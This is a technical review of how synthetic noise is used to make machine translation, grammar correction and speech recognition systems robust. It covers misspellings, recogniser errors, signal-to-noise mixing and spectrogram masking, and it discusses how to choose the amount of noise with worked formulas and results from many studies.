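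Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, though. Insertions account for more of the German errors than deletions do, yet training on deletions helped more. Three languages are too few to separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

### Slang and missing accents

Training with random edits did not consistently improve translation of social media text. Karpukhin and colleagues tested their method on Reddit posts without adding any errors to them. BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. The posts contained few spelling errors and differed from the training corpus mainly in their new words, grammar, emoticons and borrowings from English. Many variant spellings, such as "catho" for "catholique", were also too far from the standard form for one random edit to produce. The team describes the result as preliminary because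 it didn't try other kinds of noise.

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate such posts. Their starting point, a recurrent French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings, scored 14.42 BLEU on Reddit text. They then used simple rules to add noise to 100,000 of the parliamentary sentences, with spelling errors in about 4% of words and smaller numbers of random emoticons, swear words and grammatical errors. Further training on these sentences lowered the score to 13.53. The rules put swear words at random positions, which is not how people use them, and also added spelling errors to the English side, so the model learned to make mistakes in its output.

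A second method worked much better. The team translated the French sentences into English and back into French, using models trained partly on Reddit data. They added a tag to the start of each sentence to make the models produce Reddit-style text. The resulting French was informal and somewhat faulty, and the English target was unchanged. Training on these pairs raised the score to 20.49.

Vaibhav and colleagues stress that they achieved this without fine-tuning the translation model on Reddit text, but their method still depends on real data, because the models that produced the noise learned from about 19,000 real Reddit sentence pairs. Fine-tuning directly on those pairs gave a score of 23.74. The highest score, 25.75, came from training on the imitated style first and the real pairs afterwards. With only 10,000 real pairs for fine-tuning, starting with the imitated style gave 23.89,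 about the same as the full set alone.

Even the rule-based noise seemed to help prepare the model for real data, since the model scored 25.05 after fine-tuning on the full set. But some of this gain may come from the additional training, because a model that first trained on 100,000 clean sentences from TED talks reached 24.10.

Synthetic noise can also help with social media text if it contains the abbreviations and slang that people use there. In *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) trained a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. It learned to give noisy versions of 2 million sentences the same vectors that an existing encoder gave the clean originals. The noise included abbreviations, slang, keyboard errors, confusions such as "there" and "their", and digits in place of letters.

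The new encoder was up to twice as good as the old one on real posts from Twitter and Reddit, and up to 11 times as good on the kinds of artificial noise used in training. A developer who tested only on artificial noise would have greatly overestimated the benefit on real posts. The task wasn't translation, so the result doesn't show that the same noise would have helped Karpukhin and colleagues.

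Random edits also don't cover missing diacritics, another common departure from standard spelling. Latvian writers, for example, sometimes type "zala" for "zaļa". Bergmanis, Stafanovičs and Pinnis (2020), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, compared ten types of synthetic error in Latvian. When all diacritics were removed from the input, the BLEU score of a model trained on 4.5 million clean sentence pairs fell from 21.4 to 9.3. Adding a copy of the corpus without diacritics to the training data raised the score on this input to 21.2. Training on letter-level errors, such as deletions and swaps, raised it to 12.8 at most.

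The benefit even depended on whether the training and test text avoided the marks in the same way. A model trained on "zala" spellings scored 15.6 on "zalja" spellings, compared with 21.2 for a model trained on "zalja" spellings.

Bergmanis and colleagues dropped three of the ten types as redundant, including deletion and insertion. A model trained on swapped letters had scored slightly higher on deleted letters than a model trained on deletions, at 21.3 against 21.1. In the German ablation, by contrast, deletion was the most useful edit and swaps added almost nothing, but the two experiments measured different things. Bergmanis and colleagues tested only on synthetic errors and based their decision on differences of 0.4 points or less, so their result is weak evidence for leaving deletion out of a mix intended for real misspellings.

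The study is better evidence that several kinds of noise can be combined without reducing quality on clean text, even with a lot of training data. The team trained larger models on 22 to 45 million sentence pairs plus a noisy copy containing the remaining seven types of noise. For Latvian, the score on clean text was 19.4 with noise in training and 19.0 without it. On text without diacritical marks, the scores were 18.8 and 10.8.

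### Tests on real errors since 2024

Newer studies have tested synthetic noise on the mistakes that scanning software and speech recognisers make. In *Scrambled text*, Bourne (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, to correct scanned 19th-century newspapers. He first compared scanned text with correct transcriptions in three newspaper collections and calculated how often the software kept, deleted or replaced each character, or inserted another after it. He then used these rates to add errors to articles that GPT-4o had written in a period style.

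The trained model was tested on a fourth collection, whose errors were not in its training data. Its output contained 55% fewer wrong characters and 32% fewer wrong words than the original Llama model's. It also did better than models trained on real scanning errors. Corrupting characters non-uniformly worked better than corrupting them uniformly, which suggests that imitating the error pattern helped. The model restored text rather than translating it, but the result shows that a program can learn an error pattern from a limited sample and produce useful training data in any quantity.

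*PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of noise for speech translation on real recognition errors. Its method replaces a Vietnamese syllable with one that sounds similar, such as "sao" (star) for "sau" (after). It represents the pronunciation of about 9,400 syllables as vectors and draws each replacement from the five nearest neighbours. The share of damaged words and the ratio of replacements to deletions follow the errors of real recognisers.

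The team fine-tuned an existing Vietnamese-to-English model on 3,000 sentences and, in most cases, a noisy copy of each sentence. The table gives BLEU scores on correct transcripts and on transcripts from two speech recognisers. PhoWhisper makes fewer errors than the other recogniser.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct transcripts | PhoWhisper | wav2vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 33.04 | 26.25 | 22.40 |
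| Clean + random replacements | 33.13 | 27.45 | 22.77 |
| Clean + errors written by a language model | 32.59 | 26.68 | 22.88 |
| Clean + similar-sounding replacements | 33.72 | 28.29 | 23.18 |
| Clean + real recognition errors | 33.09 | 27.43 | 22.96 |
| Real recognition errors only | 32.00 | 28.06 | 23.65 |

On PhoWhisper's transcripts, training with random replacements scored 1.20 points higher than fine-tuning on clean text, and training with similar-sounding replacements scored 2.04 points higher. Random replacements, which use no information about pronunciation, thus gave more than half of the improvement. They did as well as a mix of clean text and real errors, and better than imitation recognition errors written by Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on real errors alone was best for the weaker recogniser, but it lowered the score on correct transcripts by a point.

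The advantage of similar-sounding noise may be smaller than the table suggests. Nguyen and colleagues tried seven other settings, which varied the number of neighbours and how much more often the program picked the closest ones. These scored between 27.35 and 27.96 on PhoWhisper's transcripts, on average about 0.3 points more than random replacements. COMET scores hardly differed between the kinds of noise. The method also misses many of the recogniser's errors, because more than half of PhoWhisper's substitutions were foreign terms spelt as Vietnamese syllables, such as "phit" for "feet".

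Recent models still benefit from matched noise when the errors are grammatical, but there is less evidence of transfer. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four pre-trained translation models on sentences with one wrong article, preposition or noun number. For M2M100, a model that covers 100 languages, a wrong article reduced the COMET score of English-to-Spanish translations by 1.15 points before fine-tuning and by 0.03 afterwards. On clean text, the model scored no lower than it did when fine-tuned on clean sentences.

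The team also found that the vector for an incorrect word moves towards the vector for the correct form as it passes through the encoder's layers, and that fine-tuning on errors makes the models rely more on the components that contribute to this correction. But the same program produced the errors for training and testing, so the scores measure what a model can learn from matched noise, not how it would translate real learners' writing.

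### A rule for choosing noise types

If a developer has no sample of users' errors, a mix of all four letter edits is the best-supported choice for misspellings. The mix should include deletion and insertion, leave most words intact, and use newly drawn errors at every pass. The evidence comes from the German, French and Czech experiment, which tested the model on real errors it hadn't seen in training. That experiment used letter-based encoders and small corpora, so the exact gains may not carry over to other systems.

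To check whether this mix is enough, the developer can take a sample of real input, pair each faulty word with its correct form, and count how many errors are single random-looking edits. Systematic errors, such as missing accents, abbreviations or words that sound alike, need their own generator. The Latvian results are the clearest support for this, because letter edits recovered little of the performance lost to missing accents. The case for a separate generator is weaker for words that sound alike, and random replacements are a sensible first attempt there.

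Such a generator doesn't need many real examples. *KeySense* (2026), a system for typing on a touchscreen while all ten fingers rest on it, started from a user study that yielded too few errors for training. Its developers aligned what people typed with the intended words, counted the substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps, and modelled where each finger tends to land. From these statistics they generated 146,331 training pairs for 7,700 words.

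Where no sample exists, developers can take error frequencies from published studies of spelling. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) bases its synthetic errors on research from 1997, in which confusions between "a", "e" and "i" made up 60% of vowel substitutions. The paper uses these errors to test language models, but a developer could use the same program to produce training data.

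Realistic-looking errors are not a reason to prefer one noise generator over another for training. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* had people judge typing errors in seven languages, and they found errors based on keyboard layouts more natural than random ones. This makes keyboard errors suitable for a realistic test, but they may not be better for training. In Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, training on keyboard errors did not help with real misspellings in German.

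Real errors are most useful for testing and, if there are enough of them, for the last stage of training. Repeating a short list of real misspellings throughout a corpus is a poor substitute for varied synthetic noise, as the experiment with the divided list showed, but larger collections of annotated text can work well. *Refining Czech GEC* (2025) trained models to correct grammar, first on synthetic errors and then on real ones, and got the best results when the second stage included no synthetic errors. An earlier study had recommended two synthetic examples for every real one in that stage.

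Combining synthetic and human-labelled data can also help. *OneQuery* (2026), a system that interprets search queries in online shops, added synthetic data to its human-labelled examples and raised its F1 score for spelling correction from 0.8585 to 0.8679. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed errors and wrong corrections. The gain is small, probably because the labelled examples already covered most of the errors.

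## Setting the amount of noise in text

In the linear example, training noise worked best when it was as strong as the noise at test time. For text, matching the test noise can add far too much. Sperber, Niehues and Waibel (2017), in *Toward Robust Neural Machine Translation for Noisy Input Sequences*, varied the amount of training noise and tested their models on speech recogniser output with 41 errors per 100 words. Small and moderate amounts of training noise improved the translations, but an amount close to the recogniser's own error rate gave poor results.

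### An algorithm with a single setting

The noise consists of substituted, inserted and deleted words, the three types of error counted in word error rate (WER). A single parameter, τ, sets the expected number of edits per source word. The program adds this noise to each sentence of n words in four steps.

1. It draws the number of edits from a Poisson distribution with a mean of about τ × n, cut off at n.
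2. It splits the edits among substitutions, insertions and deletions, with every possible split equally likely.
3. It draws a random position for each edit, never substituting and deleting the same word.
4. It draws the new words for substitutions and insertions from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely.

The probability of k edits is proportional to λᵏ/k! (a Poisson distribution), where λ = τ × n and n is the number of words in the sentence. At τ = 0.1, a 20-word sentence has λ = 2, so it stays unchanged in 13.5% of cases and receives one edit in 27.1%, two in 27.1%, three in 18.0% and more than three in 14.3%. A 40-word sentence at the same τ stays unchanged in 1.8% of cases.

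Two edits can split in six ways. Three of these use a single type of edit, such as two deletions, and three combine two types. Both edits are therefore of the same type half the time, compared with a third of the time if the program chose each type independently. Take this 20-word sentence:

- the old whale sleeps under the ice all winter and comes up for air only when the first cracks appear

With one substitution and one deletion, it could become:

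- the old invoice sleeps under the ice all and comes up for air only when the first cracks appear

If noise replaces "whale" with "invoice", the target translation still mentions a whale, but nothing in the new word suggests one. A misspelling such as "whle" leaves most of the word in place. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that their noise can destroy a sentence's meaning while the target stays the same.

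### Results on telephone speech

The training data were 138,819 sentences from Spanish telephone conversations between strangers, with English translations. The model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with an attention mechanism that lets the decoder consult each source word. Sperber and colleagues first trained it on correct transcripts, then continued training on noisy versions with τ between 0.01 and 0.4, starting at one-thirtieth of the original learning rate. The test transcripts had a WER of 41.3%.

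On these transcripts, the model improved only at small to moderate values of τ, and results at 0.4 were poor. The chart of these scores spans just 35 to 36.5 BLEU, so even the best setting gained no more than about 1.5 points over the baseline. On correct transcripts, where the chart spans 53 to 56, one setting beat the baseline and scores dropped quickly as τ rose. (All these scores are high because the test set has four reference translations, and a match with any of them counts.)

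Recognition errors therefore lowered the baseline's score by at least 16.5 points, and training with noise recovered less than a tenth of that loss. However, the baseline was already somewhat robust because the team had trained it with word-type dropout to make the comparison harder. This method blanks the vectors of randomly chosen source words, here at a rate of 10%.

Sperber and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on real speech recogniser output paired with correct translations. The noise in this data should have matched the noise at test time, but the model scored 32.55 BLEU, at least 2.4 points below the baseline.

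### Too much noise or too little variety

The team's explanation is that heavy noise makes the model harder to train. A decoder can predict its next word from the source sentence or from the words it has already written. After "der Wal", for example, it can use the source word "sleeps" or its knowledge of what usually follows "Wal" in German. If the source is often wrong, the German context predicts the next word more reliably, so the decoder learns to depend on it and may neglect the source even where it is correct.

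The poor result at τ = 0.4 is only weak evidence against matched noise, because the synthetic errors differed from the real ones. One third of the synthetic edits were insertions, which leave the original words in place, so the program removed or replaced about 27% of the source words. The recogniser made about five times as many substitutions as insertions or deletions, so it removed or replaced about 35%. But its substitutes often sounded like the correct word, while the program's were unrelated to it.

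The real transcripts matched the test errors in both kind and amount, but there was only one transcript per recording, so the model read the same errors at every pass. Sperber and colleagues mention this repetition and the high error rate as possible causes of the damage. The experiment can't show which was responsible because both were present. Comparing fresh noise with a single stored copy at the same τ would separate them. *MaskGEC*, a method for training grammar correction models, draws new random masks during training to increase variety.

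Fine-tuning on real recogniser output alone helped the Vietnamese model of Nguyen and colleagues, so such output is not always harmful. But that model was pre-trained and then fine-tuned on only 3,000 sentences, so the two experiments differ in more than the error rate.

The translations only partly support the explanation. A decoder that ignored its source should write fluent but unsupported text, which would lower precision, the share of the output that matches a reference. But as Sperber and colleagues increased the noise beyond the best amount, precision rose slightly and the translations became shorter. The models seem to have omitted uncertain content more than they invented content. This may be because a decoder that is unsure of every word gives long translations a low probability, so the search for the most probable translation favours short ones. Measuring how much the decoder relied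 on the source would be a more direct test, but the team didn't do this.

### How deletions improve BLEU

A simplified version of the noise that only deleted words also produced strong BLEU scores, but its precision was clearly lower than that of the full version. The difference comes from BLEU's penalty for short output. If a system writes c words and the reference has r, with c smaller than r, BLEU multiplies precision by:

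exp(1 − r/c)

Suppose one system has a precision of 37 but its output is 5% too short, and another has a precision of 36 and output of the right length. The first system's penalty factor is 0.95, which lowers its BLEU score to 35.1. The second system scores higher, at 36, although a smaller share of its output is correct.

Deletion noise lengthens the output. At τ = 0.1, the training inputs are about 10% shorter than normal while the targets keep their full length, so the model learns to produce about 11% more output per source word. Test inputs don't have these deletions, so the model produces longer output for them, which offsets its tendency to produce too little when the input is noisy.

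The team sorted all its test data by WER to see how translation length depends on input quality. The baseline's translations were about the right length on clean input but quickly became too short once the input contained even moderate noise. Translations from a model trained at τ = 0.2 shortened more gradually.

Full-length translations of faulty transcripts are not necessarily better than shorter ones. One transcript read "around the location very part", where "very part" probably stood for "where to park". A translator could guess this or leave the words out. Sperber's dissertation, *End-to-End Neural Speech Translation* (2019), cites a study of human interpreters under pressure, who omitted or simplified content about ten times as often as they replaced it with something misleading. If users also prefer omissions to wrong guesses, a developer who selects τ by BLEU alone may choose the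 wrong value.

Very small amounts of deletion noise also helped larger systems. Sperber reports three comparisons from entries to the 2017 and 2018 competitions of IWSLT, a workshop on spoken language translation. Deletions at τ = 0.01 raised BLEU from 17.9 to 18.4, 15.7 to 16.0 and 19.1 to 19.3. This setting leaves about 82% of 20-word sentences unchanged. The gains are small and could come from better output length, regularization or partly from chance.

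### Refinements that made no difference

Sperber and colleagues tried to make the noise more realistic. Drawing new words according to their frequency gave about the same gains as drawing them uniformly. Three other changes brought no noticeable improvement: choosing substitutes that resembled the original word, editing short words more often, and using five substitutions for every insertion and deletion.

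The team suggests that neural translation models learn poorly from rare examples, and that realistic error patterns are mostly rare. Two of the refinements may also have failed because of their formulas. The program used similar spelling to approximate similar sound, weighting each candidate by exp(−d), where d is the number of letter edits between it and the original word. If a word has ten neighbours at a distance of one edit and 5,000 words at a distance of six, the neighbours have a combined weight of 3.7 and the distant words 12.4, so most substitutes would still be words spelled very differently from the original.

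The preference for short words had the opposite fault. It weighted each word by exp(−length), which makes a two-letter word about 148 times as likely to change as a seven-letter one. Most edits would have fallen on words like "de" and "no", although recognisers also confuse longer words. These negative results therefore don't rule out a benefit from realistic noise, especially since Nguyen and colleagues did gain from replacing words with ones that are pronounced similarly.

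### Converting between units

A "10% noise rate" can refer to characters, words or sentences, and the difference is large. If each character has an independent probability c of being wrong and a word has L characters, the share of damaged words is:

1 − (1 − c)ᴸ

If each character is corrupted independently with probability c, a word of L letters is damaged with probability 1 − (1 − c)^L. For five-letter words, a character rate of 1% damages 4.9% of words, 5% damages 22.6%, 10% damages 41.0% and 20% damages 67.2%. At a character rate of 10%, the share of damaged words rises from 19% for two-letter words to 65% for ten-letter words. The same formula gives the share of damaged sentences when c is the word rate and L is the number of words in the sentence. A word rate of 10% leaves only about 12% of 20-word sentences intact.

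The table applies these conversions to three kinds of noise, assuming five-letter words and 20-word sentences.

| Setting | Edits per 100 words | Original words changed or removed | Sentences left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperber and colleagues, τ = 0.1 | 10 | 7% | 13.5% |
| Sperber and colleagues, τ = 0.4 | 40 | 27% | 0.03% |
| Karpukhin and colleagues, four letter edits at 10% each | 40 | 40% | 0.004% |
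| Bourne, 10% of characters | 50 | 41% | 0.003% |

Karpukhin and colleagues trained with as many edits per word as had given Sperber and colleagues poor results, but their model still improved on real misspellings. Deleting a word removes all of its information, far more than changing one letter does. Edit counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if the edits are similar in kind.

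The tokenizer can change how much a given amount of character noise affects a model. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that models with very different architectures lose quality at nearly the same rate when words are missing or wrong, but at different rates under character noise. They attribute this to tokenization, because a single wrong character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping the whole word does. A character noise rate that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

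The noise rate in the settings can also differ from the rate in the finished text. In one sample printed by Bourne, a target of 10% of characters produced a measured rate of 9%, with errors in seven of the 20 words. A target of 50% produced a measured rate of 62%, partly because his program can insert several characters in a row. It is safer to report the rate measured by comparing the corrupted text with the original than to report the target.

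Some papers state how much noisy data they add relative to the clean data. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) converts this ratio, r, into an error rate of r/(1 + r), so adding as much noise as there is clean data gives a rate of 50%, not 100%. If a developer corrupts 10% of the words in half the sentences, the rate for the whole corpus is 5%.

### Grammar correction and other tasks

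Grammar correction needs much more noise than the telephone experiment did. In *Controllable Data Synthesis Method for Grammatical Error Correction*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained transformers on 1.25 million news sentences with random insertions, deletions and replacements, and then on a similar number of real corrections. They tested ten error rates, from 10% to 100% of words, and compared the average F0.5 over three training runs at each rate. F0.5 is a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall.

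The best error rate was 40%, close to the rate of about 34% in the real training data. Synthetic data with an error rate below 30% didn't help, and at 10% or less the model did much worse than one trained only on real corrections. This is probably because the correct output in this task is nearly the same as the input, so a model trained on examples with few errors learns to copy its input and leave mistakes uncorrected. Light noise doesn't carry this risk in translation, where a model can't succeed by copying.

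Rates of 80% and above still helped. These rates remove less of the text than they suggest, because a third of the edits were insertions, which remove no words. At a rate of 80%, about 47% of the original words survive. The model also had a chance to adjust because it trained on real corrections afterward, whereas in the telephone experiment the noisy text came last.

The exact optimum is uncertain. Three runs that differed only in their random starting values scored 49.68, 47.86 and 49.19, a range of 1.8 points. With this much variation, chance can easily make two three-run averages differ by a point. The advantage of 40% over 30% is somewhat more credible because Wang and colleagues found it with several amounts of synthetic data, up to ten times the size of the real corpus.

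*An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) reports slight improvements when the share of masked words rises from 10% to 50%. But the experiment varied the kind of noise while keeping the amount at 80% of words, since it reduced insertions and deletions as masking increased. In a separate test, the study used a model to write errors into correct sentences and varied the randomness of its choices. Without randomness, the resulting training data made the correction model worse than the baseline, probably because the sentences contained too few errors.

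*Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) also warns that training is sensitive to differences in error rate between synthetic and real data. It suggests that its synthetic sentences may have been effective partly because their errors were distributed similarly to those in real data.

In Bourne's experiments on scanned newspapers, training on text with too few errors worked better than training on text with too many. This agrees with the telephone results, although his task, restoring text, was closer to grammar correction. Copying the input is less of a risk when the training text still contains many errors.

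The best amount of noise probably depends on how much of the answer a model can recover from the uncorrupted part of the input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) fine-tuned a small transformer to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the numbers corrupted. A rate of 50% worked best. The model could then get half its answers right with 90% of the numbers corrupted, up from 40%, and it did almost as well as before on clean sequences.

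| Corruption in fine-tuning | Accuracy on clean sequences |
|---|---|
| None | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.997 |
| 70% | 0.922 |
| 90% | 0.600 |

The test sequences had between 40 and 140 numbers and followed simple rules, so half the numbers in a sequence were usually more than enough to determine the next one, and few sentences are that redundant. When Garg and Beck fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on corrupted English questions, no single amount of noise was best for every task and kind of corruption. Fine-tuning generally made the model more robust, most clearly when it had to find an answer in a given passage.

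### Searching for the right amount

A search for the right amount of noise can start from the error rate in a sample of real input, measured in the same unit as the training noise. For translation, the best amount may be far below this rate, so the search should cover a wide range, which takes few runs if each value is double the last. Sperber and colleagues used roughly such a scale, with marks at 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If 10% of the words in real input contain errors, sensible values to test would be 0%, 1.25%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. For grammar correction, the results of Wang and colleagues suggest starting near the real rate and testing higher values as well. If the highest value tested gives the best results, the range was too narrow.

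Only the amount of noise should change between runs. The mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions needs particular care because some noise generators tie it to the error rate. *Robustness of Multi-Source MT to Transcription Errors* (2023) describes a generator that learns the probability of each edit from a recogniser's transcripts. The original version could only reproduce that recogniser's word error rate (WER), but the version adapted for the study can reach any chosen WER. Bourne's program sets the probability that a character stays correct and rescales the other probabilities to fit, which keeps the types of error in roughly the same proportions.

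The amount of clean training also has to stay constant. If noisy sentences replace clean ones, a higher noise rate means fewer clean examples, and either the noise or the loss of clean data could lower the score. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* avoids this by increasing the total training by a factor of 1 + r when it adds noise at a ratio of r. That study corrupts the target, but the same precaution applies to noise in the input. If the noise comes in a second stage of training, the run with 0% noise needs an equally long second stage on clean text, because otherwise the extra training could explain the improvement.

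One training run per noise level is enough to find the promising range. Two more runs each at the best level, its two neighbours and 0% then show whether the differences exceed the variation between runs. With six levels, this takes 14 runs instead of the 18 needed to run every level three times.

Each model should be tested on clean text, real noisy text and text with synthetic noise at several rates. *Word Shape Matters* (2020) trains models with a noise probability of 10% and tests them at 10%, 20% and 30%, averaging over several kinds of noise. Testing at several rates shows whether a model copes only with the amount of noise it trained on. The ratio of output length to reference length is also worth recording, because deletion noise can raise BLEU by lengthening the output.

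If the error rate varies widely between users, the program that adds the noise can draw a different rate for each sentence. *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (2024), which compared training data for correcting scanned text, offers some support for this. Models trained on synthetic errors at various rates did better than models trained on the output of a single scanning program, if there was enough data to learn the error patterns. The two datasets also contained different kinds of error, so the variation in rates may not be the only cause.

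The final choice of how much noise to add depends on what share of the real input is noisy. If training with a given amount of noise raises the score on noisy input by g points and lowers it on clean input by l points, it improves the average score over all input when the noisy share exceeds l/(g + l). With a gain of 1 point and a loss of 0.5, that threshold is one third. If only a fifth of the input is noisy, a smaller amount of noise that gains 0.6 points and loses 0.1 is better, because its threshold is one seventh.

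## Setting the amount of noise in speech recognition

Unlike text, sound has a physical measure of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). It depends on the power of the speech and of the noise, where power is the average of the squared sample values in a recording:

SNR in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

A negative ratio means that the noise is stronger than the speech. At −10 dB, for example, it has ten times the power.

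### Mixing in recorded noise

To reach a target ratio, a program multiplies every sample of the noise recording by a factor α and adds the result to the speech:

α = √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)))

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.04, the noise has a power of 0.01 and the target is 10 dB. Then α = √(0.04 / (0.01 × 10)) = √0.4, or about 0.63. Scaling the noise samples by 0.63 multiplies their power by 0.4, reducing it to 0.004, a tenth of the speech power. For the same recordings, α would be 2 at 0 dB and 0.2 at 20 dB.

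Yin, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Noisy training for deep neural networks in speech recognition*, treated each training recording as follows:

1. The program draws a type of noise, with "no noise" as one possible type.
2. It draws a target ratio from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and spread.
3. It cuts a piece as long as the speech from a random point in the noise recording, repeating the noise if it is too short.
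4. It scales this piece and adds it to the speech.

Many developers draw the signal-to-noise ratio from a fixed range. *Adversarial Joint Training with Self-Attention Mechanism for Robust End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) added noise to 90% of its training recordings at ratios between 0 and 20 dB. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) used ratios between −5 and 25 dB.

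The signal-to-noise ratio is an average over the whole recording and all frequencies, so two noises at the same ratio can harm recognition by very different amounts. Yin and colleagues trained a recogniser on 80 hours of clean recordings of people reading from the Wall Street Journal and tested it with several noises. Its word error rate (WER) was 4.31% without noise.

| Noise in the test | WER at 20 dB | WER at 10 dB | WER at 5 dB |
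|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 9.30% | 46.46% | 77.23% |
| Restaurant | 9.73% | 22.15% | 46.87% |
| Cafeteria | 8.38% | 14.27% | 25.33% |
| Car | 4.77% | 5.42% | 5.94% |

White noise covers all frequencies. Car noise is mostly low-pitched and leaves the rest of the speech intact.

### Simulating room echo

In a room, a microphone picks up the direct sound and then its reflections from the walls. A room impulse response records how late and how strong each reflection is. To simulate the room, a program adds delayed and weakened copies of the speech according to this record:

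y(t) = Σₖ h(k) × x(t − k)

Here x is the clean speech and h(k) is the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late. The ratio of direct to reflected energy is one measure of the amount of echo. With a direct sound of strength 1 and a single reflection of strength 0.5, this ratio is 1²/0.5² = 4, or about 6 dB.

Echo and noise need separate settings. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), which describes a corpus of speech with room echo, reports that word error rate (WER) falls as the share of direct sound rises. On 500 of its recordings, a recogniser had a WER of 8.00% with echo alone and 30.95% with echo plus white noise at 10 to 15 dB.

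A distant microphone also records quieter and duller speech. Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Mega-ASR*, therefore simulate distance by adding echo, filtering out some of the high frequencies and then reducing the loudness. A single severity setting between 0 and 1 controls the strength of each of their simulated effects.

### Masking the spectrogram

Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, introduced a method that needs no noise recordings. It works on the spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and makes three changes:

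1. Time warping stretches one part of the picture slightly and compresses another.
2. Frequency masking draws a width between 0 and F and blanks that many neighbouring frequency bands.
3. Time masking draws a width between 0 and T and blanks that many consecutive time steps. An optional limit, p, caps the width at a share of the recording.

The blanked areas take the spectrogram's average value. In the basic setting, F is 27 and T is 100, so one frequency mask removes 13.5 of the 80 bands on average. One time mask removes 50 steps on average, or half a second at the usual 10 milliseconds per step.

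Park and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder recogniser on 960 hours of audiobooks. The table gives the WER on the two standard test sets, neither of which contains added noise. The scores without masking come from an earlier study of the same network.

| Masks of each kind | Clean set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 13.4% |
| One | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Two | 3.6% | 9.2% |

Leaving out the frequency mask raised the word error rate on the harder set from 10.0% to 11.0%, and leaving out the time mask raised it to 10.9%. Leaving out warping raised it only to 10.1%, so the team recommends dropping warping first to save computation.

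With masking, the networks no longer fitted their training data closely, so longer training helped more. Doubling the training length reduced the WER on the harder set from 9.2% to 8.3% with two masks of each kind, but only from 13.4% to 13.3% without masks. A short trial run can therefore make heavy masking look worse than it is.

More masking did not always help. When Park and colleagues raised F from 15 to 27 on 300 hours of telephone speech, the WER rose from 9.5% to 9.7% on one test set and fell from 18.8% to 18.2% on the other. Without masking, the WERs were 12.1% and 22.6%.

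A fixed number of time masks also affects short recordings more than long ones. Two masks with T = 100 cover up to 100 steps on average, which is half of a two-second recording but only 5% of a 20-second one. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) corrects this by scaling the masking with recording length, up to 20 time masks.

### Training at one ratio and testing at another

Yin and colleagues trained separate models with white noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 dB. When the test speech also contained white noise, the model trained at the same ratio generally did best, as the theory of matched noise predicts. But the model trained at 5 dB made about ten times as many errors on clean speech as the model trained without noise. Every training recording in this experiment contained noise. When the team left some recordings clean, most of the extra errors disappeared.

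A model trained on white and cafeteria noise at 15 dB also improved on noises absent from its training data, including restaurant and train station noise. The exception was car noise, on which the model improved only when the training data included clean speech.

The team then varied the spread of the ratios around 15 dB. For the two noises used in training, a spread of 10 worked best. The paper calls this setting a variance but uses the usual symbol for a standard deviation, so the actual range is uncertain. For most unfamiliar noises, the best spread was 0.1 or less. At 0.1, almost every recording lies within half a decibel or so of 15 dB, so an effectively constant ratio worked best for most of these noises.

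Matching the decibel level is not enough if the noise itself is different. Heymans, Davel and van Heerden (2022), in *Multi-style Training for South African Call Centre Audio*, trained models on 100 hours of audiobooks, compressed like stored telephone calls, and tested them at 5 dB. They trained most of the models with noise from a different collection than the test noise, and averaged the scores over three training runs.

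| Training noise | WER at 5 dB |
|---|---|
| None | 28.06% |
| Different collection, 20 dB | 26.64% |
| Different collection, 15 dB | 23.30% |
| Different collection, 10 dB | 27.29% |
| Different collection, 5 dB | 29.29% |
| Same collection as the test, 5 dB | 19.75% |

At 5 dB, noise from the wrong collection was worse than no noise, while noise from the right one reduced the WER by over eight points. Heymans and colleagues point out that the two collections distribute their energy differently, so their signal-to-noise ratios are hard to compare. This explains why 5 dB was not the best setting, but not why 15 dB was so much better than both 10 and 20 dB. These differences are much larger than the variation between training runs, so chance in training is unlikely to have caused them.

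### Recognisers trained on very large collections

The experiments from 2015 and 2022 used networks that classify short stretches of sound, combined with a separate language model. Recent recognisers learn from far more varied audio and start out much more robust. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports tests on audiobooks mixed with music and noise. Parakeet's word error rate was 1.92% with practically no noise, 2.15% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, 4.82% at 0 dB and 12.21% at −5 dB. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents recognisers for more than 1,600 languages and groups the languages into three sets by how much training data they had. In each set, the version with a language model as decoder got no more than 10% of characters wrong, even on the noisiest 1% to 5% of recordings.

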